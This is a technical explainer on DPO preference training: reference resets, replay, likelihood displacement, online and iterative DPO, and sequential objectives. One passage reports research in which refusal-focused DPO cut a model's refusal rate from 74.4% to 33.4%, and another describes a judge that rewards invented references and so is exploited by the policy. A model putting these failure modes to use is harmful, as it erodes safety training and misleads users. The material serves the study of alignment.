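A separate reward model has the same infinite optimum because developers fit it with the same Bradley–Terry formula. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that this optimum causes less trouble there because developers regularize the reward model, which keeps its rewards finite and the KL penalty effective. DPO has no separate reward model to regularize, so developers have to rely on measures such as early stopping.

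One test of the argument used a problem with three possible answers and no language model. The data contained one comparison of each pair: A beat B, B beat C, and A beat C. After 18,000 training steps, DPO had driven the probability of A to 1 for every value of $\beta$ tested.

Their alternative, IPO (identity preference optimization), replaces the logistic loss with a squared distance from a finite target:

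$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[\left(g_\theta - g_{\text{ref}} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^{2}\right]$$

The IPO loss is lowest when the gap has grown by $1/(2\beta)$, which is a margin of 0.5. If the gap grows further, the gradient changes sign and reduces it. Suppose the reference model writes two answers equally often and every label favours the first. IPO's optimal policy writes the first answer 51% of the time with $\beta = 10$, 62% with $\beta = 1$ and 99.3% with $\beta = 0.1$. DPO's optimal policy writes it 100% of the time in all three cases.

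However, a finite gap does not keep the whole policy close to the reference. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) argues that the pairs almost never constrain the policy enough to give IPO a unique optimum, so its KL penalty can fail as well. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues themselves give an example with three answers, A, B and C, and data that compare only A and B. The loss fixes the ratio between A and B but leaves C free. With $\beta = 1$, a policy that writes A, B and C 50%, 30% and 20% of the time has almost the same loss as one that writes them 5%, 3% and 92% of the time.

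There is little evidence that IPO's finite target helps a language model retain earlier preferences. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-7B on three tasks in sequence (dialogue, summaries of Reddit posts and completions of film reviews) and replayed 5% of the earlier data. On a scale from 0 to 1, IPO averaged a final score of 0.736 and DPO 0.758. Backward transfer was −0.028 for IPO and −0.024 for DPO, a difference that could be due to chance. Their appendix attributes IPO's identity mapping to DPO and describes IPO in terms that fit a different ranking method, so it is uncertain which loss produced which numbers.

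### Replay after a reset

If the first round of DPO brings a pair to margin 4 and the developer replays it in the second round, the pair's gradient weight at the start of that round depends on the reference model.

| Pair in the second round | Fixed reference | Reset reference |
|---|---|---|
| Old pair with the same label | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| Old pair with the label reversed | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| New pair whose gap the first round left unchanged | 0.50 | 0.50 |

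With a fixed reference, DPO gives very little weight to a pair the model has learned and a lot to a pair that contradicts it. Resetting the reference to the current model makes $g_{\text{ref}}$ equal to $g_\theta$ for every pair, so all margins return to zero and DPO weights every pair equally, as it did at the start of training. Li and colleagues' phrase about equal force describes DPO well just after a reset, although their own formula uses the unadapted model as the reference.

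The difference grows with each round. If every round trains on the old pair for as long as the first did, the training-time formula gives the following margins, measured against the original model.

| Rounds | Fixed reference | Reset reference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 2 | 4.7 | 8 |
| 3 | 5.1 | 12 |
| 5 | 5.6 | 20 |

Replay after a reset also counts the same judgements more than once. In the four-batch example, a second batch of labels moved the policy with a reset reference from 73% to 88%. Replaying the first batch after a reset would do the same, even though nobody had made a new judgement. With a fixed reference, the replay would leave the policy at 73%.

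The reset helps retention in one way. When training on new pairs shrinks the gap of an old pair, the old pair's margin becomes negative and its gradient weight rises above 0.5, so replay counteracts the loss from the start. With a fixed reference, a pair at margin 4 has to lose much of that margin before replay has a noticeable effect. However, the reset also causes replay to push pairs that have lost nothing.

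A developer could avoid that drawback by treating old and new pairs differently: storing each pair's reference gap $g_{\text{ref}}$ from the round in which the model first learned it, and reusing it whenever the pair returns. COPR stores a finite target for each replayed response, which serves a similar purpose.

In an early version of the COPR paper, Zhang and colleagues claim that replay widens DPO's gap between chosen and rejected responses on the stored pairs, causing it to overfit them. As evidence, the published version reports that this gap in probability grew considerably under DPO as training moved through the three tasks, and that DPO's text became less varied. The share of distinct two-word sequences, a common measure of variety, was 0.42 for DPO, 0.66 for COPR and 0.69 for human writing.

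This confirms that the gap widens. Overfitting is a stronger claim, because it means the model gets better on the stored pairs but worse on unseen examples from the same tasks. The test scores don't establish whether this happened. In the early version, DPO with replay forgot slightly less than COPR (backward transfer of −0.024 compared with −0.029), while in the published version COPR improved to −0.019. Zhang and colleagues report no DPO run without replay, so the loss of variety could come from DPO alone.

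Zhang and colleagues also tried replacing COPR's constraints on old tasks with plain replay. In the early version of the paper, the average score fell from 0.774 to 0.755, which they attribute to overfitting. An unbounded margin cannot explain this drop, because the replay used COPR's own loss, which has a finite target. They also don't specify whether they reset DPO's reference between tasks. A direct test would compare a fixed and a reset reference on the same replayed pairs.

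### How the chosen response loses probability

The margin can also grow while the chosen response becomes less likely. Suppose the chosen response's log-probability falls from −50 to −60 while the rejected response's falls from −52 to −90. With $\beta = 0.1$, the margin rises from 0 to 2.8 and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.06, but the policy is now about 22,000 times less likely to write the chosen response. The probability removed from these two responses has to go to others, and the DPO loss does not control which ones.

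Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this decline likelihood displacement and study it in a simple setting in *Unintentional Unalignment*. Their prompts contain a statement and a question about whether the model agrees, and each answer is a single token. They fine-tuned each model on the preferred answers, then ran DPO on one randomly chosen prompt, and repeated this DPO run ten times with different prompts. The table shows the largest drop during each run, averaged across runs.

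| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of chosen answer | Opposed or different answers that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | – |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | – |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | Yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | – |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

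In the rows with a dash, probability went mainly to harmless variants of the chosen answer, such as the same word in lower case. When the chosen and rejected answers had similar meanings, some probability went to answers with the opposite meaning.

In these runs, Razin and colleagues found displacement with one prompt and one token, and in models that had skipped the fine-tuning stage before DPO. This corrected the explanations of other researchers, who had blamed limited model capacity, the interaction of many training examples or tokens, or the fine-tuning. IPO gave similar results, as expected from a loss that fixes only the gap between two responses.

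Their explanation starts from how a model scores tokens. The model turns the prompt into a list of numbers, the hidden vector, and compares this with a vector for each token. The closer the match, the higher the token's score. A DPO step moves the hidden vector in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected one's. Whatever the two have in common cancels, and the remainder can point towards a token that appears in neither answer.

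A made-up example shows how this can favour the wrong answer. The first number in each vector stands for agreement and the second for emphasis, so Yes is (2, 0), No is (−2, 0) and Never is (−3, 1). Training the model to prefer No over Never moves the hidden vector in the direction (1, −1). One full step changes the score of Yes by +2, of No by −2 and of Never by −4, so the gap between the scores of No and Never widens by 2, as the loss requires. If the model starts with Yes at 5%, No at 85% and Never at 10%, it ends with Yes at 76%, No at 24% and Never at 0.4%.

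For longer responses, Razin and colleagues measure similarity with the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \lVert H_w \rVert^{2}$$

Here $H_w$ is the sum of the hidden vectors from which the model predicts each token of the chosen response, and $H_l$ is the same sum for the rejected response. A higher score means that the model represents the two responses more similarly, and their theory predicts more displacement for such pairs. The score depends on the model, so a developer who uses it to filter stored pairs would have to recompute it as the model changes.

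The effect can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on preference pairs meant to teach it to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate on SORRY-Bench fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Training had moved probability from the preferred refusals to responses that complied. Removing the pairs with high CHES scores prevented this and worked better than adding a supervised fine-tuning term that raises the probability of preferred responses.

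A different mechanism applies when training pushes down a response the model already rarely writes. The gradient step lowers that response's score and raises every other response's score in proportion to its own current probability. Suppose four responses have probabilities of 70%, 20%, 9% and 1%, and training pushes down the last one. A large step (size 2) changes the probabilities to 87%, 9%, 3% and 0.04%. The most likely response gains, while the second and third lose probability although training did not target them. If training pushes down the first response instead, a step of the same size gives 48%, 37%, 13% and 1%.

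Ren and Sutherland named this the squeezing effect in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (2024). They used it to explain why running DPO for too long on responses from another source makes even the chosen ones less likely. As a remedy, they proposed fine-tuning the model on both the chosen and rejected responses before DPO, so that the rejected ones are less improbable when DPO pushes them down.

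The squeezing effect cannot explain the single-token results. When both answers are one token long and each token's score can change independently, DPO's upward push on the chosen answer cancels the side effects of its downward push on the rejected one. Longer responses diverge at some word, and after that point the rejected text is only pushed down. This shifts probability towards the model's most likely words, and the shift can spread to other responses because the model uses the same parameters for all of them.

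Replaying pairs after a reference reset creates the conditions for squeezing. By the end of the first round, the rejected response in a learned pair is usually much less likely than at the start. With a fixed reference, DPO then barely lowers its probability any further. A reset raises the pair's gradient weight back to 0.5, so replaying the pair pushes down a response that the policy already almost never generates.

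Resetting the reference does not necessarily make displacement worse. Gorbatovski and colleagues found that, in a small artificial problem, less probability moved to responses outside the data when the reference was updated during training. A renewed push strengthens the chosen response as well as weakening the rejected one, and which effect is stronger depends on how the model represents the two responses.

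### Too much optimization within one run

Displacement is one form of the over-optimization that Fu and Xue blamed for the decline in their third round. Over-optimization can also occur within a single run. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), a follow-up to the DPO paper, Rafailov and other researchers trained Pythia models of several sizes to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and a third loss, each with a range of values for $\beta$. GPT-4 judged the summaries. As the policy moved away from the reference model, quality rose and then fell. The decline often began before the model finished one pass over the data.

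IPO also declined, which suggests that infinite margins are not the only cause. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) proposes another. A policy that can represent only certain reward functions has to infer rewards for responses outside the dataset from those in it, and the inferred rewards can be badly wrong. In a constructed example, DPO moves probability to responses outside the dataset and makes both the chosen and the rejected ones less likely than under the reference model when $\beta$ is below $1/(2\log n)$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons. This threshold is about 0.054 for 10,000 comparisons and 0.036 for a million.

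A larger $\beta$ would prevent the error in this example, but it would also limit improvements that the data support. Adding a supervised fine-tuning term fails on the same example. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* therefore replaces DPO's KL penalty with one based on the chi-squared divergence, which penalizes large increases in a response's probability more heavily.

A developer who runs DPO repeatedly might stop each round at the KL divergence where quality peaked in the first round. If the reference is reset each round, that limit applies to each round separately, so the policy can still move past the point where its answers were best.

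## Pairs written by an older model

Stopping a round early limits how far stored pairs can push the policy, but it does not make those pairs more relevant to what the policy now writes. The customer-service assistant described earlier came to reply in two sentences, while its stored pairs compared rambling, three-paragraph answers. DPO can still train on such pairs because a policy assigns a probability to any text, even text it would never produce. Suppose the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers are −200 and −210. Training might widen the gap from 10 to 30, which gives a margin of 2 at $\beta = 0.1$ and a low loss. The assistant almost never writes either answer, before or after training. Its two-sentence replies change only because they depend on the same weights, and the pair provides no evidence of whether they improved.

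### The coverage argument

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, explain mathematically why DPO depends so heavily on which responses the data contain. Their analysis assumes that the reference model writes the responses. DPO then has a performance guarantee if there is a constant $C$ such that, for every policy $\pi$, every prompt and every response,

$$\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} \le C$$

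They call this condition global coverage. Let $J$ be the objective DPO starts from, which is average reward minus the KL penalty, and let $\varepsilon$ be the mean squared error of DPO's implicit reward on responses from the reference model. Under global coverage, DPO's policy falls short of the optimal $J$ by at most a constant times $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$.

The condition is very demanding. For any response, some policy gives it probability 1, so the reference model must give every possible response a probability of at least $1/C$. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ texts of 100 tokens, so $C$ must be at least that large, which makes the guarantee useless in practice.

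Without global coverage, DPO can fail badly even when it fits the data well. Song and colleagues prove this with three responses, which I illustrate here with made-up numbers. Let $\beta = 0.1$, and let the reference model write A and B equally often and C never. A and B are equally good, so the optimal policy also writes each half the time. Suppose DPO's implicit reward is 0.1 too low for both. The policy then writes A and B about 18% of the time each, and C about 63% of the time. The mean squared error is only 0.01 and the margin between A and B is exactly right, but the KL divergence from the reference model is infinite.

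Reinforcement learning with a separate reward model does not have this problem, because it computes the KL penalty on responses that the policy itself writes. Once the policy starts to write C, the penalty rises. If all rewards lie between $-R$ and $R$, the optimal policy's KL divergence is at most $2R/\beta$, because beyond that the penalty would exceed any possible gain in reward. The data then need to cover only policies within that bound. This is a much weaker condition, though Song and colleagues note that even a policy with a modest KL divergence can make a rare response vastly more likely.

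Hybrid preference optimization (HyPO) is a repair to DPO based on this argument. It keeps the DPO loss on stored pairs and adds a KL penalty calculated on fresh responses from the current policy, which need no labels. On summaries of Reddit posts, with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, the win rate was 44.4% with DPO and 50.5% with HyPO, and the KL divergence fell from 69 to 49. With Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 Instruct model, the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 28.4% for DPO and 30.7% for HyPO. On MT-Bench, which scores two-turn conversations out of 10, DPO lowered the model's score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it at 8.09.

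HyPO's fresh responses have no labels, so they can hold the policy back but can't be used to tell which of its new answers are better. Some of the probability that the stored responses lose goes to good new ones. Song and colleagues describe a case in which a model correctly raises the probability of an unseen response while lowering that of both responses in the data. For example, a model might start with a long, a medium and a short answer equally likely, and place the medium one halfway between the other two. If labellers prefer medium to long, a large training step might leave the long answer at 9%, the medium one at 24% and the short one at 67%. The model has generalized well if people like brevity but gone too far if they find the short answer too curt, and only a comparison between medium and short could reveal which.

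### Offline and on-policy training compared

On-policy training usually brings in extra labels or a stronger judge, which makes it hard to compare fairly with offline training. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, removed that advantage. They trained an 11-billion-parameter preference model to stand in for people and used it to relabel four public datasets. In the offline runs, they trained the policy directly on these pairs. In the online runs, they trained a second preference model on the same pairs and used it to label new responses from the policy. The policy and this second model each had 770 million parameters. All runs used the IPO loss, but Tang and colleagues expect DPO to behave similarly.

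The 11-billion-parameter model then compared each trained policy's answers with those of a strong fixed policy. In both kinds of run, quality rose and then fell as the policy's KL divergence from its starting point grew. At the same divergence, the online policies were generally better, and they peaked higher on all four datasets. The difference was clearest for summarization and helpfulness.

To match the online runs, a policy has to train on relevant responses while it is writing similar ones; having them somewhere in the dataset is not enough. Tang and colleagues tested whether the responses alone explain the online advantage. They saved every pair from an online run, shuffled them and trained a new policy offline on the result, so that it saw the same responses and labels in a different order. On three datasets this policy did little better than the ordinary offline runs. It came close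 to the online result only on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. A little shuffling did no harm, but beyond a certain amount performance dropped sharply.

Tang and colleagues also built a dataset from the better responses of the finished online policy, but offline training on it barely improved on the starting model. Offline training worked better when at least one response in each pair came from the starting model. Pairs from a much better model can therefore be as poor a match for the starting model as pairs from an outdated one.

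The shuffling result may be weaker for current models. As Tang and colleagues increased the policy's size to 3 and then 11 billion parameters, shuffled online data recovered more of the advantage on two of the three datasets they examined. The original offline data caught up more slowly.

Their measurements also cast doubt on the common practice of monitoring DPO by how often the implicit reward ranks stored pairs correctly. Offline policies reached 60 to 70% on this test and online policies stayed below 50%, yet the online policies wrote better answers. Among the offline runs, accuracy on stored pairs hardly correlated with answer quality.

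Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, studied when fresh responses matter. They designed tasks in which the reward depended only on response length. In one, the best responses were the shortest, which the starting model rarely wrote. In another, the best responses were of average length for the data, which it wrote often. They then varied how many responses the policy generated before training on them, so larger batches contained staler responses. With PPO, smaller, fresher batches gave better results when the shortest responses were best, but made almost no difference when responses of average length were best. The advantage was larger when the stored preference data also differed from what the starting model wrote.

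DPO on fresh responses followed the same pattern. It learned faster than ordinary DPO and PPO and ended with better policies when the best responses were rare. When those responses were common, all the methods did about equally well. Tajwar and colleagues found that fresh responses also helped on AlpacaFarm, a benchmark of general instructions, but they used two other training methods there, so their evidence on DPO itself comes from artificial tasks.

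For a stream of preferences, this suggests that fresh responses matter little when a new batch requires only small changes to the model's behavior. They should matter most after preferences reverse, when people want answers that earlier training rounds have made rare.

### Online and iterative DPO

DPO needs no new loss to train on fresh responses. The developer only changes where the pairs come from:

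1. Draw a prompt and sample two or more responses from the current policy.
2. Have a person, a reward model or another language model rank them.
3. Make a preference pair, for example from the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked responses.
4. Take a DPO step on the pair.
5. Return to step 1 with the updated policy.

In online DPO, sampling and training alternate at every step. In iterative DPO, the developer generates responses to thousands of prompts and trains on all of them before sampling again. The model changes during each round, so the pairs come from an older version of it, but people have time to label them. Tang and colleagues found that slight shuffling was harmless, which suggests that short rounds work nearly as well as sampling at every step.

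In *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) use the usual gradient. The sampled responses also depend on the policy's weights, but the gradient ignores this dependence and treats each pair as fixed data. They call their version online AI feedback (OAIF) because a language model ranks the responses. The policy was the smallest version of Google's PaLM 2, and the judge was a large version. They showed the judge each pair in both orders and averaged its scores so that it could not favour whichever response came first. The original fine-tuned model served as the reference throughout.

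On Reddit summaries, the win rate of ordinary DPO against the starting model fell sharply after about 3,500 training steps. Online DPO overtook it after 4,000 steps and kept improving. For the final comparison, Guo and colleagues picked the best model from each kind of training, so this late drop does not explain the difference. Three human raters then scored the answers from 1 to 5.

| Task and loss | Online better | Tie | Offline better | Average score, online and offline |
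|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, DPO | 63.7% | 28.6% | 7.7% | 3.95 and 3.46 |
| Helpfulness, DPO | 58.6% | 21.2% | 20.2% | 4.08 and 3.44 |
| Harmlessness, DPO | 60.3% | 35.9% | 3.8% | 4.41 and 3.57 |
| Summaries, IPO | 64.8% | 31.5% | 3.7% | 3.84 and 2.93 |
| Summaries, SLiC | 71.4% | 27.0% | 1.6% | 3.85 and 3.23 |

The SLiC loss stops increasing a pair's margin once it reaches 1. All three losses gave similar results, which suggests that the source of the pairs matters more than the loss. Raters also compared four summaries side by side and chose online DPO's 58% of the time, ordinary DPO's 7%, and those of two reinforcement learning methods 6% and 3%. The rest were ties.

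But the online policy trained on its own responses with labels from a large language model, while the offline policy trained on other models' responses with labels from people. Some of the gain may come from the judge, which was much larger than the policy and gave new labels throughout training. Tang and colleagues' experiment is better evidence that training on fresh responses itself helps, since both arms started from the same labels.

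A judge that only picks a winner also loses information, because a narrow win and an overwhelming one produce the same label. In *Direct Advantage Regression*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2025) instead ask the judge for a numerical score and use it to weight supervised fine-tuning on the policy's own responses. They report that the scores agreed with human judgements more often than AI preferences did, and that the resulting models outperformed OAIF.

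### Gains and their limits over several rounds

Some developers let the model judge its own answers. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), the model writes answers, scores them when prompted to act as a judge, and trains on the resulting pairs with iterative DPO. Both its answers and its judging improved over the rounds. The paper calls this a "virtuous circle" but says the improvement will probably level off in realistic settings.

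*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) ran this method for four rounds, with a control on answer length, and compared it with an extension that also trains the model on pairs of its own judgements. Each round used 5,000 prompts. The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and average answer lengths in characters.

| Round | Self-rewarding: win rate | Length | Meta-rewarding: win rate | Length |
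|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.9% | 1,983 | 27.9% | 1,949 |
| 2 | 30.4% | 1,940 | 32.7% | 2,001 |
| 3 | 34.9% | 1,967 | 35.5% | 2,064 |
| 4 | 35.5% | 2,005 | 39.4% | 2,003 |

Self-rewarding gained 3.5 points in the second round, 4.5 in the third and only 0.6 in the fourth. Meta-rewarding still gained 4 points in the fourth round, so the plateau was not a limit of iterative DPO itself. A better judge is a plausible explanation for the difference, although the third round of meta-rewarding trained only on pairs of answers, so any benefit from training on judgements must have carried over from the first two rounds.

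Other runs got worse. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) compares ranking new responses by the implicit reward of a DPO-trained model with ranking them by a language model judge. Both methods did worse in the third round. With the judge, the length-corrected win rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model rose from 20.3% to 21.8%, then fell to 16.9%. The paper suggests that reusing the same prompts in every round may have caused the decline. That would fit the way rewards accumulate when the reference model is reset, which happens even when the responses are new.

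#### Longer answers

Tajwar and colleagues cite evidence that preference labels usually favour much longer responses. With stored pairs, training compares only responses of the lengths already in the dataset. In iterative DPO, once the policy has learned to write longer answers, the next comparison is between longer answers, and a judge with the same bias picks the longest.

One remedy is to subtract a penalty of $\alpha$ per token from the reward before deriving the loss. If $|y|$ is the length of a response in tokens, the derivation of DPO goes through as before and gives

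$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(m_\theta + \alpha\,(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big)\Big]$$

Suppose one of two equally good answers is 100 tokens longer, and labellers choose the longer one 73% of the time. Ordinary DPO would learn a margin of 1 in its favour. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the length term equals 1, so the best margin is zero and the policy learns nothing from the difference in length. Choosing $\alpha$ is difficult because people sometimes prefer a longer answer for its content.

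Developers can also control length when they select or label the pairs. In the four-round comparison above, average length stayed between 1,940 and 2,064 characters while the win rates rose by 8.6 and 11.6 points, so improvement does not depend on longer answers. Guo and colleagues told the judge to prefer shorter responses. Average length fell from about 120 tokens to about 40, and the answers were still better than the starting model's.

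#### Less varied answers

Tajwar and colleagues show that on-policy reinforcement learning and losses that push down rejected responses are "mode-seeking", meaning they concentrate probability on some of the good responses instead of spreading it over all of them. This is part of why these methods learn quickly, but when training is repeated in rounds, it also reduces what the model can learn in the next round.

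In the earlier example with four batches, two responses sampled from the original model differ half the time. With a reset reference, the policy writes A 73%, 88% and 95% of the time after the first three rounds, and the chance that two samples differ drops to 39%, 21% and 9%. When labellers then come to prefer B, 91% of the sampled pairs contain the same answer twice, so they provide no information about the change. Sampling eight responses instead of two would raise the chance of getting both answers to about 32%. Including responses from an older model, or from a different one, would help more.

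Long answers are rarely identical, but they can become so alike that a label carries little information. Razin and colleagues also found that DPO can make the chosen response less likely on such pairs. Direct evidence of narrowing is limited. Zhang and colleagues found a loss of variety, but they were training on different tasks with replay, not on fresh responses.

#### Errors inherited from the judge

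Using a reward model as the judge moves the mismatch to the reward model, which was trained on stored pairs and so also scores responses unlike those in its training data. Tang and colleagues measured the effect by comparing their second preference model with the larger one that stood in for people. The second model's accuracy was highest on responses from early in the online run and declined as the policy drifted, but it stayed well above that of the policies' implicit rewards.

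Selecting the best of many responses makes such errors worse. Suppose a judge overrates answers with confident but invented references, and one answer in ten contains them. At least one such answer appears for 19% of prompts with two samples per prompt, and for 57% with eight. The policy then learns to write more of these answers, so they are more common in the next round.

When a model judges its own responses, there is no independent judge to catch the mistake. Tang and colleagues found that none of their policies, online or offline, ranked its own responses significantly better than chance when judged by its implicit reward. Their policies were small, and asking a model to evaluate an answer in words is a different test from computing its implicit reward, but the result is still a reason to check any self-judging model against new human labels between rounds.

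### Fresh responses with an outdated judge

All these experiments kept the preferences fixed. Tang and colleagues, for instance, used a single frozen model in place of human opinion. The experiments show that fresh responses help a policy meet a given standard, but they don't address how to keep that standard up to date.

In the example of the chatbot whose readers have tired of emoji, the developer samples new responses every day but labels them with a reward model trained on last year's labels. Whenever one response has emoji and the other doesn't, the reward model picks the one with emoji. These pairs are on-policy, but their labels are wrong. Training on them may even do more damage than replaying last year's pairs, since DPO learns efficiently from responses that the policy generates.

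The length experiment by Guo and colleagues shows how a developer can avoid this when the change is known and easy to describe. They changed the judge's instructions without collecting new human labels, and the policy's responses changed accordingly. With a reward model, the same change would have required retraining. But a developer can only write instructions for changes that someone has already noticed. To discover that readers have tired of emoji, the developer has to ask them about responses that differ in emoji use.

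### How developers have used DPO

Meta's technical report on Llama 3 (2024) describes six rounds of large-scale post-training. In each round, annotators compared responses from the latest models, and Meta used the results to train a reward model, select responses for supervised fine-tuning and run DPO. Meta trained the reward model on all the preference data collected so far, but ran DPO mainly on the newest batches, whose responses were closer to what the current model wrote. Older comparisons that were no longer used for DPO still influenced the policy, because the reward model trained on them was used to select the fine-tuning examples.

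Releases from 2025 generally use DPO for one stage in a longer sequence. Lambert gives four examples:

| Model | Date | Role of DPO |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM 3 | July 2025 | After supervised fine-tuning, on written-out reasoning |
| Olmo 3 | November 2025 | After supervised fine-tuning, on written-out reasoning |
| LFM2 | November 2025 | Length-normalized loss on partly on-policy data, before reinforcement learning on checkable answers |
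| Nemotron 3 | December 2025 | Combined with a second loss in one offline stage, on data scored by a reward model |

According to Lambert, most DPO training now uses labels from a strong language model instead of from people. He also reports that including some responses from the model being trained helped in Tülu 3, an earlier open project he worked on.

Olmo 3's developers chose pairs differently, based on the research conclusion that the difference in quality between the two responses matters more than which models wrote them. They could therefore take the chosen response from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and the rejected one from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. This seems to contradict Tang and colleagues, who found that a larger difference between the responses did not help when neither came from the starting model. The two results may be compatible if Olmo 3's starting model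 already wrote much like the models that supplied the pairs. Lambert describes Olmo 3's recipe as heavy on distillation, meaning much of the training text came from other models, and thinks DPO works especially well in such cases.

Lambert suggests that DPO is less prominent at the leading laboratories because most of them have the engineering resources for methods with higher peak performance. He points out that DPO moves toward a solution determined by the dataset and $\beta$, whereas online reinforcement learning takes each step on newly sampled responses and can adjust the KL penalty during training.

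## What happens to earlier preferences when DPO is run in sequence

The experiments with fresh responses used the same standard of quality throughout. Bhandari and colleagues changed the objective between two rounds of DPO and measured how the second round affected the preferences learned in the first. They tested four pairs of objectives, each in both orders. After the second round, the model did worse on the first objective in some of the eight sequences and better in others.

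### Two rounds in both orders

Bhandari and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Meta's instruction-tuned model, with LoRA adapters, small sets of low-rank weight changes added while the original weights stay frozen. The adapter had about 84 million parameters, roughly 1% of the model's total. Each round made one pass over the data with $\beta = 0.3$ and took between 58 and 875 steps.

HH-RLHF supplied the helpfulness and harmlessness objectives. PKU-SafeRLHF supplied the same two, but many of its harmlessness pairs compare a refusal with a clearly unsafe answer, so those labels are easier to learn. HelpSteer2, which rates each answer from 0 to 4 on several qualities, supplied verbosity and coherence. UltraFeedback supplied instruction following and honesty.

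The tests measured average margin and accuracy on held-out pairs, both relative to the original model. Accuracy here is the share of pairs for which the gap between the chosen and rejected responses is wider than under the original model. The original model therefore has a margin of 0 and an accuracy of 50%. The table shows results for the objective that the model learned first.

| Dataset | First objective, then second | Margin after round 1 | Margin after round 2 | Accuracy after round 1 | Accuracy after round 2 |
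|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Harmless, then helpful | 0.925 | 0.707 | 67.0% | 61.4% |
| HH-RLHF | Helpful, then harmless | 0.731 | 0.228 | 66.1% | 55.4% |
| HelpSteer2 | Verbosity, then coherence | 4.048 | 3.776 | 86.1% | 80.1% |
| HelpSteer2 | Coherence, then verbosity | 0.925 | 0.720 | 66.0% | 57.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmless, then helpful | 14.071 | 16.930 | 95.6% | 95.9% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpful, then harmless | 0.622 | 1.230 | 67.3% | 57.4% |
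| UltraFeedback | Instructions, then honesty | 8.195 | 15.114 | 85.1% | 87.8% |
| UltraFeedback | Honesty, then instructions | 5.331 | 13.114 | 82.4% | 84.1% |

On HH-RLHF, training on harmlessness after helpfulness erased 69% of the helpfulness margin, while the opposite order erased only 24% of the harmlessness margin. Neither margin fell all the way back to its level before training. On HelpSteer2, coherence lost 22% of its margin and verbosity 7%, but the absolute losses were similar, at 0.21 and 0.27. Verbosity looks more robust mainly because its margin was more than four times as large to begin with.

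Both UltraFeedback objectives improved. A single round on instruction following had brought honesty to 84.3% accuracy, and a single round on honesty had brought instruction following to 85.8%, so the two sets of pairs reward much the same answers. The second round nearly doubled the instruction-following margin but added only 2.7 points of accuracy. A developer would expect such a gain from training on a similar preference again after a reset.

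### What the averages hide

On PKU-SafeRLHF, the helpfulness margin doubled while helpfulness accuracy fell by 10 points. This can happen because the margin is an average, so a few large gains can outweigh many losses. Suppose seven of ten pairs have a margin of 1.3 after the first round and the other three have a margin of −1. The average is about 0.6. If six pairs have a margin of 6 after the second round and four have a margin of −6, the average rises to 1.2, but accuracy falls from 70% to 60% because one pair fewer has a positive margin.

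Harmlessness training on this dataset appears to scatter the helpfulness pairs in this way. When this training came first, it left helpfulness with a margin of 0.761 but an accuracy of 51.4%, hardly better than chance. Bhandari and colleagues therefore treat the fall in accuracy as the clearer sign of degradation.

They also followed each pair individually, using a different margin that doesn't need a reference model. This margin is the average log-probability per token of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. They sorted the pairs by their margin after the first round, divided them into quarters, and calculated how much each quarter's margin changed in the second round. In the table below, positive numbers mean that the model came to favour the chosen response more.

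| Sequence | Pairs that gained | Average change | Lowest quarter | Second | Third | Highest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF: harmless, then helpful | 47.5% | −0.013 | −0.025 | −0.024 | +0.005 | −0.009 |
| HH-RLHF: helpful, then harmless | 39.3% | −0.042 | 0.000 | −0.044 | −0.030 | −0.093 |
| HelpSteer2: verbosity, then coherence | 60.9% | +0.023 | −0.011 | +0.005 | +0.016 | +0.083 |
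| HelpSteer2: coherence, then verbosity | 43.1% | +0.004 | +0.035 | +0.007 | −0.007 | −0.019 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF: harmless, then helpful | 71.8% | +0.080 | +0.032 | +0.055 | +0.084 | +0.151 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF: helpful, then harmless | 51.3% | +0.024 | +0.017 | 0.000 | +0.015 | +0.064 |
| UltraFeedback: instructions, then honesty | 80.8% | +0.314 | +0.106 | +0.104 | +0.240 | +0.805 |
| UltraFeedback: honesty, then instructions | 78.3% | +0.332 | +0.019 | +0.048 | +0.234 | +1.027 |

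A developer who tracks only the average margin would miss losses on individual pairs. In the coherence row, the average hardly changed, but more than half of the pairs lost margin. Even in the UltraFeedback sequences, which had the largest gains, about a fifth of the pairs got worse.

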